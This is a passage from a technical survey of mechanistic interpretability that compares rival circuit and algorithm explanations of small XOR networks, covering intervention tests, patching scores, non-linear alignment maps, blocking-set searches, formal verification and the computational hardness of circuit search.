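Reading a neuron as a logic gate treats it as having two values. The search requires only a boundary between activations and ignores differences between those on the same side. Anyone who reads the neuron as a gate is therefore claiming that these differences don't matter to the rest of the network.

Each of the four intermediate neurons in the 24-assignment circuit must have at least three levels, because the list gives two boundaries for each neuron and both separate some inputs from others. If every neuron had just two levels, each would have one boundary, and there would be only one pattern of bits instead of six.

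The three levels of u1 and u2 follow the number of 1s in the input. A three-valued variable for that number describes both neurons without choosing between NAND and NOR, and the circuit outputs 1 when the number is one. The paper's general definition of a mapping allows such variables, but its experiments use only binary ones. This description is simpler, but if we assign the variable to u1 and u2 together, passing an interchange intervention is not evidence for it. The variable is certain to pass because copying both neurons copies the circuit's entire first layer.

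In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) measured how often trained neurons take at most two values. They trained MLPs with ReLU neurons on the complete truth tables of random logic formulas, then recorded every hidden neuron's activation on every input. The networks reproduced 98.7% to 99.9% of the truth tables without error. But only about 10% of first-layer neurons took at most two values, and the average across the hidden layers was about 20%. Rounding to six decimal places and allowing small deviations around two central values gave almost the same results.

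The paper also proves that a ReLU neuron with B inputs, random weights and no added constant has more than two values with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{B+2}{2^B}$$

for three or more inputs, if the weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. With ten inputs this is about 98.8%.

The percentages may not carry over to the XOR networks. With two inputs, a direct calculation for the same kind of random neuron gives a probability of only one half. The networks also seem to use a different type of neuron. One of the printed boundaries for u1 is −0.003, so some activation lies below it, and a ReLU neuron cannot output a negative number. The two boundaries in the appendix list are stronger evidence about these networks.

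Li and colleagues infer that roughly 80% of the neurons in their MLPs don't compute any logic gate, but this conclusion is stronger than their measurement supports. A neuron that outputs a + b works as an OR gate if the next neuron responds only to whether that sum is above 0.5. Whether the extra levels matter depends on how later neurons use them, and testing this requires an intervention, such as the run that moves u1 from its highest level to its middle one.

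They tried a looser check, counting a neuron as 1 whenever its activation was at least as high as on the all-zero input. After this conversion, between 55% and 57% of neurons across the hidden layers exactly matched a gate applied to two neurons or inputs from the previous layer. Most of these matches were to the constant gate TRUE, so they warn against taking the matches as evidence of real logic.

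However, the rule can produce that result by itself. A ReLU neuron that is off on the all-zero input has an activation of 0 there, and its activation can never go lower, so the rule assigns it 1 on every input. For example, a neuron that outputs a + b − 1 when this is positive and 0 otherwise is 1 on (1,1) and 0 on the other inputs. It is a perfect AND gate, but the rule labels it TRUE. The check therefore cannot be used to count how many of the neurons behave as useful gates.

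### A formal rule for sameness

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. A network implements an interpretation if some permitted translation maps its internal states to the interpretation's variables and keeps the two matched under interventions.

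To allow for approximate matches, they measure the distance between the two sets of implementations. Let I(A) be the set of networks that implement interpretation A, and let d(F, G) be the distance between two networks' internal values on the task. Then

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) = \max\left( \sup_{F \in I(A_1)} \inf_{G \in I(A_2)} d(F,G),\; \sup_{G \in I(A_2)} \inf_{F \in I(A_1)} d(F,G) \right)$$

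The distance between two interpretations is the largest gap between an implementation of either one and the nearest implementation of the other. The interpretations are approximately equivalent if this distance is below a chosen tolerance ε.

Sun and Toneva prove that the distance is zero if each interpretation can be translated into the other and applying one permitted translation after another is also permitted. If a translation may swap 0 and 1, Formulas 1 and 2 meet this condition and count as one interpretation under the rule. Negating the labels turns either formula into the other, and negating them again undoes the change.

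Gate assignments 1 and 2 remain separate. We could build a network whose output neuron fires when v1 and v2 are both 0. This network would implement assignment 1 but not assignment 2, even if both assignments matched the network on every ordinary input.

The rule handles location differently from the definition of incompatibility. Sun and Toneva treat the location of an algorithm's steps as part of the translation. If the permitted translations include putting OR on either n0 or n2, the two mappings of formula 1 belong to one interpretation. Méloux and colleagues count them as two incompatible explanations. Sun and Toneva's count is enough for someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses, but someone who wants to know which neuron to edit needs the count from Méloux and colleagues.

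The result therefore depends on which translations are allowed and how much detail the interpretations must preserve. Sun and Toneva prove that without a fixed level of detail the comparison becomes trivial. Any two networks with the same outputs share a description with only an input and an output, so would always count as equivalent. Every explanation of XOR on both lists would then count as the same. They conclude that a meaningful comparison requires accepting some non-identifiability.

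They also propose a method for estimating whether two networks share an interpretation without first finding it. It creates variants of each network by changing components that do not affect its behaviour, then checks whether a network's internal activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network. The score, called congruity, is near 1 if this comparison cannot distinguish the two networks and near 0 if it always can.

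The researchers tested the method on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They designed six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score may also reflect how closely two algorithms are related. But congruity compares networks, so it cannot distinguish between two readings of one XOR circuit, which start from the same network.

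### Whether several explanations are a problem

Having several explanations may be harmless even if they really differ. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour, helps people control it or supports good decisions. On this view, researchers should state what an explanation is for and judge it by that purpose.

In a dispute over methods such as distributed alignment search, the two sides were partly asking for different things from an explanation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that interventions on directions in activation space can activate normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation can misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, in part, that the explanation still predicted and controlled the model's behaviour. Making the goal explicit removes some of the disagreement.

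The pragmatic reply works well for formulas 1 and 2, because anyone who uses either one will make the same predictions and the same edits. It also works for two mappings that place OR on different neurons, as long as both pass the interventions the user cares about. The user then has two ways to change the output. Problems can still arise if the user changes several steps at once, because the IIA tests steps one at a time.

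All 24 gate assignments predict the circuit's ordinary outputs, so they are equally good for that purpose. But someone who wants to control the circuit by changing u1 has to know whether moving it from its (0,0) level to its (0,1) level will change the answer, and the two halves of the list give opposite predictions. Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical experimental predictions. The comparison fits the De Morgan pairs better than the gate assignments, because a single run could reveal the conflict between the assignments' predictions.

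## Retesting the surviving circuits with interventions

The circuit-first search accepts a circuit if it gives the right answer on all four inputs when it runs alone. A harder test might leave only one circuit. *Which Circuit is it?* (2026), a series of four LessWrong posts by the pseudonymous Unruly Abstractions, lists every circuit in a small XOR network, keeps the ones that pass this first test, and puts them through increasingly hard tests. The ranking of the circuits comes from this one network, so it illustrates what each test can detect but not which kind of circuit usually does best.

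### The tie on four inputs

The text describes two hidden layers of two neurons each. The neurons use the tanh function, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The network outputs a single number, and its answer is 1 if that number is positive and 0 if it is negative.

The paper groups circuits by node mask and numbers each mask. The numbers reach at least 47, but a network with two hidden layers of two neurons allows only 3 × 3 = 9 masks, because a circuit must keep at least one neuron in each hidden layer. Two layers of three neurons would allow 7 × 7 = 49, so the tested network may have been wider than described.

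Several node masks had a perfect circuit. Many of these masks did not contain one another, so they were not just one circuit with different spare neurons attached. Each mask also had several edge masks that passed. To keep the comparison manageable, the first tests covered only the most connected version of each node mask, postponing the choice of connections. The two leading candidates were circuits 34 and 44, which tied on the four inputs.

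### Noisy and scaled inputs

Comparing only the answers ignores the size of the outputs. Outputs of 0.1 and 5 both count as 1, but a small disturbance could make the 0.1 negative. The author therefore added noise to the inputs and compared each surviving circuit's answers and raw outputs with those of the whole network.

Under noise, every circuit sometimes disagreed with the network, but circuits 34 and 44 remained close. Near (0,0), circuit 44 seemed to follow the network's numbers better, while circuit 34 agreed with the network's answers more often overall. Inputs far outside the training range, such as (0,10) in place of (0,1), where the right answer is still 1, did not clearly separate the two circuits either.

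Such tests can break some ties between the hand-built network's perfect circuits, but not all. The network's neurons h1 and h3 fire when a + b is at least 0.5, and h2 fires when a + b is at least 1.5. In one of the nine perfect circuits, h1 receives only a and h3 receives only b. On the noisy input (0.3, 0.3), the whole network outputs 1 because the sum of 0.6 turns on h1 and h3. The circuit outputs 0 because each of these neurons receives only 0.3 and stays off. But no input can separate the circuit of h1 and h2 from the circuit of h3 and h2, because h1 and h3 are exact copies.

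The example also shows how a circuit can outperform the network it is supposed to explain. The input (0.3, 0.3) rounds to (0,0), so the correct answer is 0, which the circuit gives but the network does not. *Which Circuit is it?* reports similar cases in a trained network. These are failures of explanation because the circuit is supposed to reproduce the network's mistakes too.

### Training with and without noise

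Those cases come from a second network, which the author trained with almost no noise (a standard deviation of 0.001, compared with 0.2 for the first network). Méloux and colleagues found that training noise changes how many circuits pass, and here it also affected how the circuits compared.

In the second network, the tests separated the circuits more but gave conflicting rankings. Circuit 44 withstood noise better than circuit 47 but did worse on inputs far from the training range. The author found no principled way to choose between these rankings.

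In the author's explanation, a network trained only on the four exact inputs has to be right at those points, but its behaviour elsewhere depends on chance details of training. Noise adds examples around each point, so the network has to learn more of the boundary between the answers 0 and 1. Its circuits then tend to follow that boundary too, although training doesn't require this, since it scores only the whole network.

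The author suggests that tests on outputs are more reliable when the network is close to the true rule, but calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. Each condition had only one network, so the difference could also be partly chance. The label 44 refers to the same choice of neurons in both networks, but the weights differ, so the two results are for different circuits.

### Interventions inside and outside the circuit

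The next tests change activations directly. Changing a neuron in the circuit should change the circuit's output in the same way as the whole network's output. Changing a neuron outside the circuit should leave the network's output the same, because the circuit is supposed to contain everything that matters. Each test uses either normal values, close to those that the four inputs produce, or extreme ones.

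| Neurons changed | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | Normal | Circuit 34 follows the network slightly better than circuit 44 |
| Inside the circuit | Extreme | Most circuits pass |
| Outside the circuit | Normal | Circuits 34 and 44 both pass easily |
| Outside the circuit | Extreme | Every circuit fails |

The extreme values inside the circuit gave little information, probably because tanh flattens out for large inputs. The tanh of 3 is already 0.995, and the tanh of 30 is 1 to many decimal places. An extreme value pushes later neurons to the end of their range in both the circuit and the network, so the outputs match even if the two normally work differently.

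Extreme values outside the circuit have the opposite weakness. Any neuron with a path to the output may overwhelm everything else if its activation is large enough. In the hand-built network, setting h3 to 100 on the input (1,1) makes the output fire, whatever h1 and h2 do. The author correctly concludes that the boundary between a circuit and the rest of the network leaks, but a leak that appears only at values the network never produces has little bearing on how it normally computes XOR.

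Circuit 34 had the better average over the four tests, but the author did not consider the gap large enough to decide between the two circuits. Almost all of the lead came from the test that used normal values inside the circuit. Both circuits did well on two of the other tests and similarly badly on the third.

### Four patching scores

The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats the whole circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment. The author applies interchange interventions, also called patching, between a run on one input (the clean run) and a run on another (the corrupted run). Four scores describe what happens to the clean answer:

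- *Sufficiency*: copying the circuit's clean activations into the corrupted run brings the clean answer back.
- *Necessity*: copying the circuit's corrupted activations into the clean run makes the clean answer disappear.
- *Completeness*: copying the environment's clean activations into the corrupted run does not bring the clean answer back.
- *Independence*: copying the environment's corrupted activations into the clean run leaves the clean answer in place.

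A high score is good on all four, whereas the completeness score of Arora and colleagues is best at 0.

Several circuits had perfect sufficiency and necessity on the four inputs, so these scores did not break the tie. Circuit 34 scored higher than every other circuit on both completeness and independence. These two scores, which are computed by patching the environment, were the first to clearly separate the candidates.

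The two wins may be one result counted twice. Suppose the scores compare only the answers 0 and 1, and use every pair of inputs with different answers, in both directions. Copying the circuit's activations from (0,1) into a run on (0,0) then tests both sufficiency, with (0,1) as the clean input, and necessity, with (0,0) as the clean input. The circuit passes both tests if the output becomes 1 and fails both if it stays at 0. Over all the pairs, sufficiency and necessity must therefore be equal. Completeness and independence must be equal for the same reason.

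The sufficiency test patches the circuit, while the independence test patches its environment. In the sufficiency test, the circuit's neurons are fixed at their clean values, so the corrupted neurons around them cannot affect them. But the network originally computed those clean values partly from neurons outside the circuit. In the independence test, the circuit's second-layer neurons have to recompute their values with corrupted neurons among their inputs. A circuit that depends on neurons it leaves out can therefore pass the sufficiency test and fail the independence test.

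The hand-built network has only one hidden layer, so no hidden neuron depends on another, and all four scores are the same. For the circuit of h1 and h2, the environment is h3. The table combines values from two inputs with different answers, and each row stands for two pairs.

| h1 and h2 take their values from | h3 takes its value from | h1 + h3 − 2·h2 | Output | Output the circuit should produce |
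|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,1) or (1,0) | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | (0,1) or (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit scores 6/8. It fails when h1 and h2 are off and h3 turns the output on by itself. The circuit of h3 and h2 also scores 6/8, and the three neurons together score 8/8. Patching therefore ranks a larger circuit above both of the smallest ones, which tie.

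Patching the environment generally favours larger circuits, because they leave fewer components outside that could interfere. The whole network has no environment, so it passes automatically. A high score is therefore more impressive for a circuit that leaves out much of the network.

### The connections are still undecided

After finding a winning node mask, the author returned to the different edge masks of circuit 34. The leading edge masks all had the same patching scores, even though some did not contain one another. The author suspects that activation-based methods have reached their limit here and proposes studying the weights next.

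The equal scores may follow from how patching works. Patching replaces a neuron's activation in the whole network with a copied one, regardless of which connections the circuit is supposed to include, so two circuits with the same neurons undergo the same test. Seven of the nine perfect circuits in the hand-built network keep all three hidden neurons, which is why all seven score 8/8.

Interventions on individual connections can still distinguish these circuits. If we run the hand-built network on (0,0) and change the signal from b to h1 from 0 to 1, h1 turns on and the output changes to 1. In a circuit that lacks this connection, the output would stay the same, so that circuit fails the test. The same test works for the other connections into h1 and h3, and only the circuit with all nine connections passes every time. Activations are therefore enough to identify the connections in this network,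 provided that we change the signal along one connection and not the whole neuron.

### How redundancy produces ties

A network that computes XOR need not have several perfect circuits. Hadad and colleagues write XOR as a sum of two ReLU neurons:

$$a \oplus b = \text{ReLU}(a-b) + \text{ReLU}(b-a)$$

One neuron is on for (1,0) and the other for (0,1), so neither can replace the other. Of the 64 edge masks over the network's six connections, only the one that keeps all six gives the right answer on every input. The ties in the hand-built network come from the copy of its OR neuron, not from the task.

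Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), explain how such redundancy misleads a search for circuits. They consider a neuron or larger component that receives signals from several others, and distinguish three patterns:

- In an AND gate, removing any one of the incoming connections nearly eliminates the receiver's effect on the output.
- In an OR gate, the effect survives as long as one connection remains.
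- In an ADDER gate, each connection contributes separately, so each removal weakens the effect.

Most searches begin with a clean run and corrupt one connection at a time, keeping the connections whose corruption changes the output. This method, which Chen and colleagues call noising, works for AND and ADDER gates, but in an OR gate the other branch can keep the output the same when one is corrupted. A search that removes connections one at a time therefore keeps only one branch, and which one depends on the order in which it tests them, as with h1 and h3. A method that estimates each connection's effect separately can miss both.

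Denoising starts with the corrupted run and restores one connection at a time. In the hand-built network, with (0,1) as the clean input and (0,0) as the corrupted one, noising either OR neuron alone doesn't change the output, because the other neuron keeps it on. But restoring either neuron in the (0,0) run turns the output on, so denoising finds both.

Denoising has the opposite problem with AND gates. The neuron h2 fires only when it receives a 1 from both inputs. If both signals start at 0, restoring only one leaves h2 off, so neither connection seems to matter.

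Chen and colleagues therefore run both procedures and compare the results. They classify connections that only noising finds as parts of AND gates, connections that only denoising finds as parts of OR gates, and connections that both find as parts of ADDER gates. The two circuits must be about the same size, because if one search keeps many more connections than the other, the comparison mislabels some ADDER connections as AND or OR. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the classification has no category for XOR gates.

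They tried this on GPT-2 small. Removing one connection from a supposed OR gate had little effect, while removing two had more. The first result is nearly true by definition, since noising misses a connection when removing it does little. The second is better evidence that the connections back each other up. In one well-studied task, in which the model must work out who receives an object, the connections into OR gates came almost entirely from components with the same function, while AND gates usually combined components with different functions.

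If a search chooses arbitrarily between the branches of an OR gate, repeated searches should disagree less once they include both branches. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair differed. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the same task, the combined method reduced the average difference by about 22 connections for ACDC, which tests connections one by one, and by about 90 for Edge Pruning, which learns a mask by gradient descent. The reduction was only about 5 for EAP, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients. This small reduction fits the explanation, because EAP tends to miss both branches of an OR gate, so it doesn't choose between them.

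### Removing the two smallest circuits

Chen and colleagues check whether a circuit leaves out a branch by removing the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Arora and colleagues use a similar completeness test.

The two smallest perfect circuits in the hand-built network both fail this test. The circuit of h1 and h2 fails because h3 still computes OR, and the circuit of h3 and h2 fails because h1 does. The test shows that each circuit is incomplete, but it gives them identical scores.

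An older, stricter definition of completeness requires the circuit and the whole network to still behave alike when we remove the same neurons from both. The circuit of h1 and h2 has only four cases to check.

| Neurons removed from both | What the circuit computes | What the network computes | Inputs on which they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | XOR | XOR | 0 |
| h1 | always 0 | XOR | 2 |
| h2 | OR | OR | 0 |
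| h1 and h2 | always 0 | OR | 3 |

The second row shows that the network still computes XOR, with no change in its output, when h1 is removed. Someone who trusted this circuit would expect it to stop. The other small circuit is misleading about h3 in the same way.

In large networks, researchers can try only a sample of the possible removals. Using five samples, Chen and colleagues found that the standard deviation of this older score exceeded its average for two of the three existing search methods they tested and roughly equaled it for the third. They prefer to remove the whole circuit once, which gives much steadier results but does not show which predictions fail.

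*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that interventions on single components resolve the same kind of tie in its example, where two nodes copy the input and the output is on if either copy is on. If the input is 0 and we set one node to 1, the output becomes 1, but a circuit with only the other node predicts 0. Each single-node circuit fails when we change the node it omits, so only the circuit with both nodes survives.

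The paper also shows that adding exact tests can only reduce the set of explanations that pass. This guarantee doesn't extend to rankings of imperfect explanations. Once every circuit fails at least one test, as happened in *Which Circuit is it?*, a new test can reverse their order. In the two-node example, we know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, but the paper describes finding them as an open problem in larger networks, where backup pathways may become active only in some contexts.

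### Choosing the smallest circuit

Choosing the smallest circuit would avoid all these tests, but it can leave a tie, as it does in the hand-built network. *Which Circuit is it?* considers counting connections and reports two perfect circuits with the same node mask and number of connections, but different connections.

A better definition of simplicity cannot always break a tie between circuits either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this for its example by swapping the two duplicate nodes, which leaves the network unchanged. Any measure of simplicity that treats the two nodes alike must therefore give both single-node circuits the same score. The same argument applies to h1 and h3. Even a formal proof that a circuit is as small as possible would not break such a tie.

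The analysis of OR gates suggests that ties for the smallest circuit could be very common in larger networks. According to Chen and colleagues, the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour contains every connection of the AND and ADDER gates but only one from each OR gate. If a network has ten separate OR gates with two branches each, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 circuits tie for the smallest.

Even when one circuit is smaller than all the others, it may be the wrong one. Méloux and colleagues object that an extra node is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation. In the hand-built network, the smallest circuits omit a neuron that affects the output, and a larger circuit does better on the intervention tests that detect this omission.

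The smallest circuit is still a sensible choice for someone who wants a compact network that computes XOR by itself, and it doesn't matter which of the two copies they keep. But predicting what happens when h1 is switched off requires knowing about h3. If the only evidence is that the circuits reproduce the outputs, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the possibilities, which here means stating that either OR neuron is enough.

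## Mathematical results on how many explanations can fit

The number of explanations that pass depends on which mappings a search allows. Méloux and colleagues map each step of an algorithm to a group of neurons, while distributed alignment search (DAS) maps it to coordinates found by rotating a layer's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such limits, and under a few conditions, any network has a perfect mapping to any algorithm that computes the same outputs.

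### The conditions and the idea of the proof

As in DAS, an intervention transforms the activations of a layer, copies some of the transformed coordinates from a source input, reverses the transformation and runs the rest of the network. DAS allows only rotations, while the theorem allows any reversible function. It has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. All finite texts meet this condition.
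- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer (input-injectivity), so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it (output-surjectivity).
- The network is large enough to give every intermediate variable its own neuron, in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

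The proof assigns a code to each activation vector that can reach a layer, choosing the codes so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole vector. Because of injectivity, each coordinate is then enough to determine the value of any variable in the algorithm.

An intervention mixes coordinates from different codes into a code that no ordinary run produces. Ordinary runs therefore don't constrain which activations this mixed code maps back to. The proof maps it to activations that make the network give the same output as the algorithm after the same intervention. Surjectivity guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough of them to give each mixed code its own, which keeps the transformation reversible.

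The hand-built XOR network does not meet the injectivity condition, because its hidden neurons have the same activations on (0,1) and (1,0). For the same reason, no transformation can give it a perfect mapping for the algorithm with R = a AND NOT b, S = b AND NOT a and output = R OR S.

A tiny change is enough to meet the condition. Suppose that h1 outputs 1.1 instead of 1 when it fires and a is 1.

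| a | b | h1 | h2 | h3 | h1 + h3 − 2·h2 | output | code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1,1,1) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | (2,2,2) |
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 | (3,3,3) |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | (4,4,4) |

The extra 0.1 never changes the output, even if we copy neurons between runs, so still no group of neurons carries R. But we can now put R on the first coordinate of the code and S on the second.

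With (0,0) as the base, copying R from (1,0) changes the code to (3,1,1). The algorithm then outputs 1, so we turn this code into activations that switch the output on, such as h1 = 5 with the others at 0. Copying R from (0,1) instead gives (2,1,1). The algorithm then outputs 0, so we turn it into activations that leave the output off, such as h2 = 5 with the others at 0.

Of the 4³ = 64 codes, 60 are mixed. If we fill in all 60 this way, the mapping has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, and it still passes when R and S change together. But the mapping is a lookup table we wrote ourselves, so we learn nothing from it about how the network computes XOR.

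### Perfect scores in untrained networks

Proving that such mappings exist does not show that anyone could find them in practice, so Sutter and colleagues repeated DAS with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation.

One task, taken from the original DAS experiments, was hierarchical equality, which involves comparing two pairs of objects. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer for two algorithms that compute equalities as intermediate steps. This drop seems to show where the network keeps the results of its comparisons. With the more flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of where those results were kept.

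The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on randomly initialised networks, where guessing would give about 50%. An untrained network does not solve the task, so the theorem does not guarantee a perfect map for it.

The other task was indirect object identification. If a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with Kristi giving something away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

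The largest model's accuracy on the task began to rise only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start, while a linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This pattern makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that preference. Networks may store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Once non-linear maps are allowed, there is no principled limit on how complex they may be.

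Testing on unfamiliar inputs can reveal some of the false matches. When the test sentences contained only names absent from the map's training data, the IIA was low, so the map had probably learned facts about particular names. XOR cannot be checked this way because it has only four inputs and a search uses all of them.

### The limits that the enumeration studies impose

Méloux and colleagues search a far smaller class of mappings. Each variable has two values and its own group of neurons, and the gate-assignment search splits a neuron's activations at a single boundary. If a neuron has four different activations on the four inputs, one boundary can produce only three truth tables. Labelling each activation freely would produce 2⁴ − 2 = 14 non-constant truth tables, including XOR.

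The search can reject formulas only because of these limits. In the appendix network, 52 of the 56 formulas had no perfect mapping. Without the limits, the theorem gives a perfect mapping to every formula whose steps fit into the network, provided the network's activations differ on all four inputs, as they usually would in a trained network with smooth neurons. The count of 12 perfect minimal mappings therefore depends on both the network and the class of mappings allowed.

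The theorem does not explain away the multiplicity that Méloux and colleagues found, because several placements passed even within their restricted class. It also does not change the number of perfect circuits, because testing a circuit by deletion requires no mapping.

### Finding a smallest circuit through blocking sets

The usual restriction on circuits is size. The hand-built network has four perfect circuits from which nothing can be removed, but only two of them have the smallest possible size. A search that removes one connection at a time can end at any of the four, and its result doesn't show whether a smaller circuit exists.

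Hadad and colleagues find a smallest circuit by looking at what breaks the network. They define a blocking set as a group of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. A hitting set contains at least one member of every blocking set, so every working circuit is a hitting set. A minimum hitting set is one with the fewest members.

Hadad and colleagues prove a duality between working circuits and blocking sets when the test for a working circuit meets a condition described below. A minimum hitting set of all the blocking sets is then a smallest working circuit, and a minimum hitting set of all the working circuits is a smallest blocking set. Finding a minimum hitting set is a hard problem in general, but existing solvers often handle it well.

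The method looks for small blocking sets first. For the hidden neurons of the hand-built network, it takes two rounds:

1. Remove each neuron alone. Only the removal of h2 breaks the network, so {h2} is a blocking set, and the minimum hitting set is also {h2}. The neuron h2 alone always gives an output of 0, so it is not a working circuit.
2. Remove each pair that does not contain h2. The only such pair is h1 and h3, and removing it breaks the network. There are now two minimum hitting sets, {h1, h2} and {h2, h3}. Both work, so the smallest circuits have two neurons.

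The failed first round shows that every working circuit has at least two neurons, because it must contain h2 and h2 alone does not work. In larger networks, the search can stop early and still give a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit.

We can also treat each connection as a component. The minimal blocking sets are then the three connections into and out of h2, each on its own, and seven pairs of other connections. Exactly four hitting sets are minimal, and they are the four circuits from which no connection can be removed. Two of these circuits tie for the smallest, with six connections each. The duality recovers this tie, but a solver that returns only one minimum hitting set will not reveal it.

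### When adding a neuron breaks a circuit

The condition for the duality is monotonicity, which means that adding components to a working circuit never stops it from working. Deletion satisfies this condition in the hand-built network, but not in every network.

In the earlier version with two extra neurons that fire whenever a is 1, h4 adds 3 to the output sum and h5 subtracts 3. The circuit of h1 and h2 computes XOR. If we add only h5 to it, the sum on (1,0) falls from 1 to −2 and the answer is wrong.

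The blocking-set search goes wrong here because it identifies blocking sets by removing components from the whole network. Removing either h4 or h5 alone breaks the network, so the search counts each as a blocking set. It returns a circuit of four neurons (h2, h4, h5 and one of the OR neurons), although two are enough.

Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity with a stricter test. The circuit must match the network for every value in the range that the missing components can take on a chosen set of inputs. Adding a component to the circuit fixes that component at its true value for the current input. If that value is in the range, the smaller circuit has already passed with it, so the larger one passes too. The argument also requires that values from different inputs can be combined freely.

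If the test is monotonic, trying to remove each component once leaves a circuit that would fail the test if any component or group of components were removed. A different circuit with fewer components may still pass.

### Guarantees over a continuous range of inputs

Most tests of circuits use a finite list of inputs, and a circuit that passes may still fail on an input very close to one on the list. Formal verification can rule out such failures for every input in a range. Hadad and colleagues join a network and a copy of its circuit into one larger network with shared inputs. A program called a verifier then calculates an upper limit on how far the two outputs can differ. If that limit is below a chosen tolerance, the circuit is guaranteed to match the network within that tolerance on all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

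They compared this method with ordinary sampling on four image tasks. Each circuit had to explain the network's outputs on a batch of three images and on all small changes to those images. In the table, the components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters, which are groups of neurons, for the other three tasks.

| Task | Components in the network | Average circuit size, sampling | Robust circuits, sampling | Average circuit size, verification | Average time, verification |
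|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (predicting a number) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

With verification, every circuit was robust, because the search removed a component only when the verifier could certify the smaller circuit. The resulting circuits had only about one to three extra components on average. The main drawback was that verification took longer than sampling, which took less than a second.

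The hand-built network shows that a guarantee of this kind does not make the circuit unique. Suppose a and b may each differ from their exact values by up to 0.2. Near (0,1), a + b is between 0.6 and 1.4, so h1 and h3 are on and h2 is off. If h1 receives only a and h3 receives only b, then h1 is off and h3 is on, which still gives the right answer. Similar arithmetic works near the other three inputs. All nine perfect circuits therefore agree with the network on every input in these ranges, and all nine could receive a certificate.

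Under the stricter test, which also varies the missing neurons, more than one circuit can still tie for the smallest that passes. On the input (0,1), the circuit of h1 and h2 gives the right answer whether h3 is 0 or 1, and the circuit of h2 and h3 gives the right answer whatever the value of h1. No smaller circuit passes. If the test must cover all four inputs, only the full set of three hidden neurons passes.

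The guarantees of Hadad and colleagues are also local, because they cover a few images and the inputs near them. For some images, the search found a circuit as small as the lower bound from the blocking sets. This proves that no smaller circuit exists for those images, but there might be others of the same size.

### How hard it is to find and count circuits

Better algorithms and faster computers can extend an exhaustive search, but computational complexity theory gives reasons to expect limits. The theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Researchers usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. If a problem is NP-hard, no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, which is an open question.

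Adolfi and colleagues classified many versions of circuit search in MLPs. Their sufficient circuits correspond to the perfect circuits of the XOR studies. In the table, a "small" circuit has at most a given number of neurons.

| Task | On known inputs | On every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a small sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the small sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
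| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron whose removal breaks it | polynomial time | open |

An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Here, checking means running the circuit on the known inputs. Covering every possible input is probably harder, because even the check can be enormous when a network with 50 input bits has about 10¹⁵ possible inputs. Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems with this additional difficulty, and #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP. For XOR, the two columns hardly differ because the four known inputs are the only possible ones.

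The search remains intractable even for shallow networks, under another unproved assumption like P ≠ NP. Approximation doesn't help in general either. For example, under the same kind of assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

Neuroscientists face a related problem when they look for the neurons that a behaviour depends on. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that finding minimal sets of such neurons is PSPACE-hard, and so thought to be harder than NP-complete problems. The proof works by showing that simulating the neural circuits is already that hard. An MLP doesn't have this source of difficulty because it produces an output in one pass through its layers.

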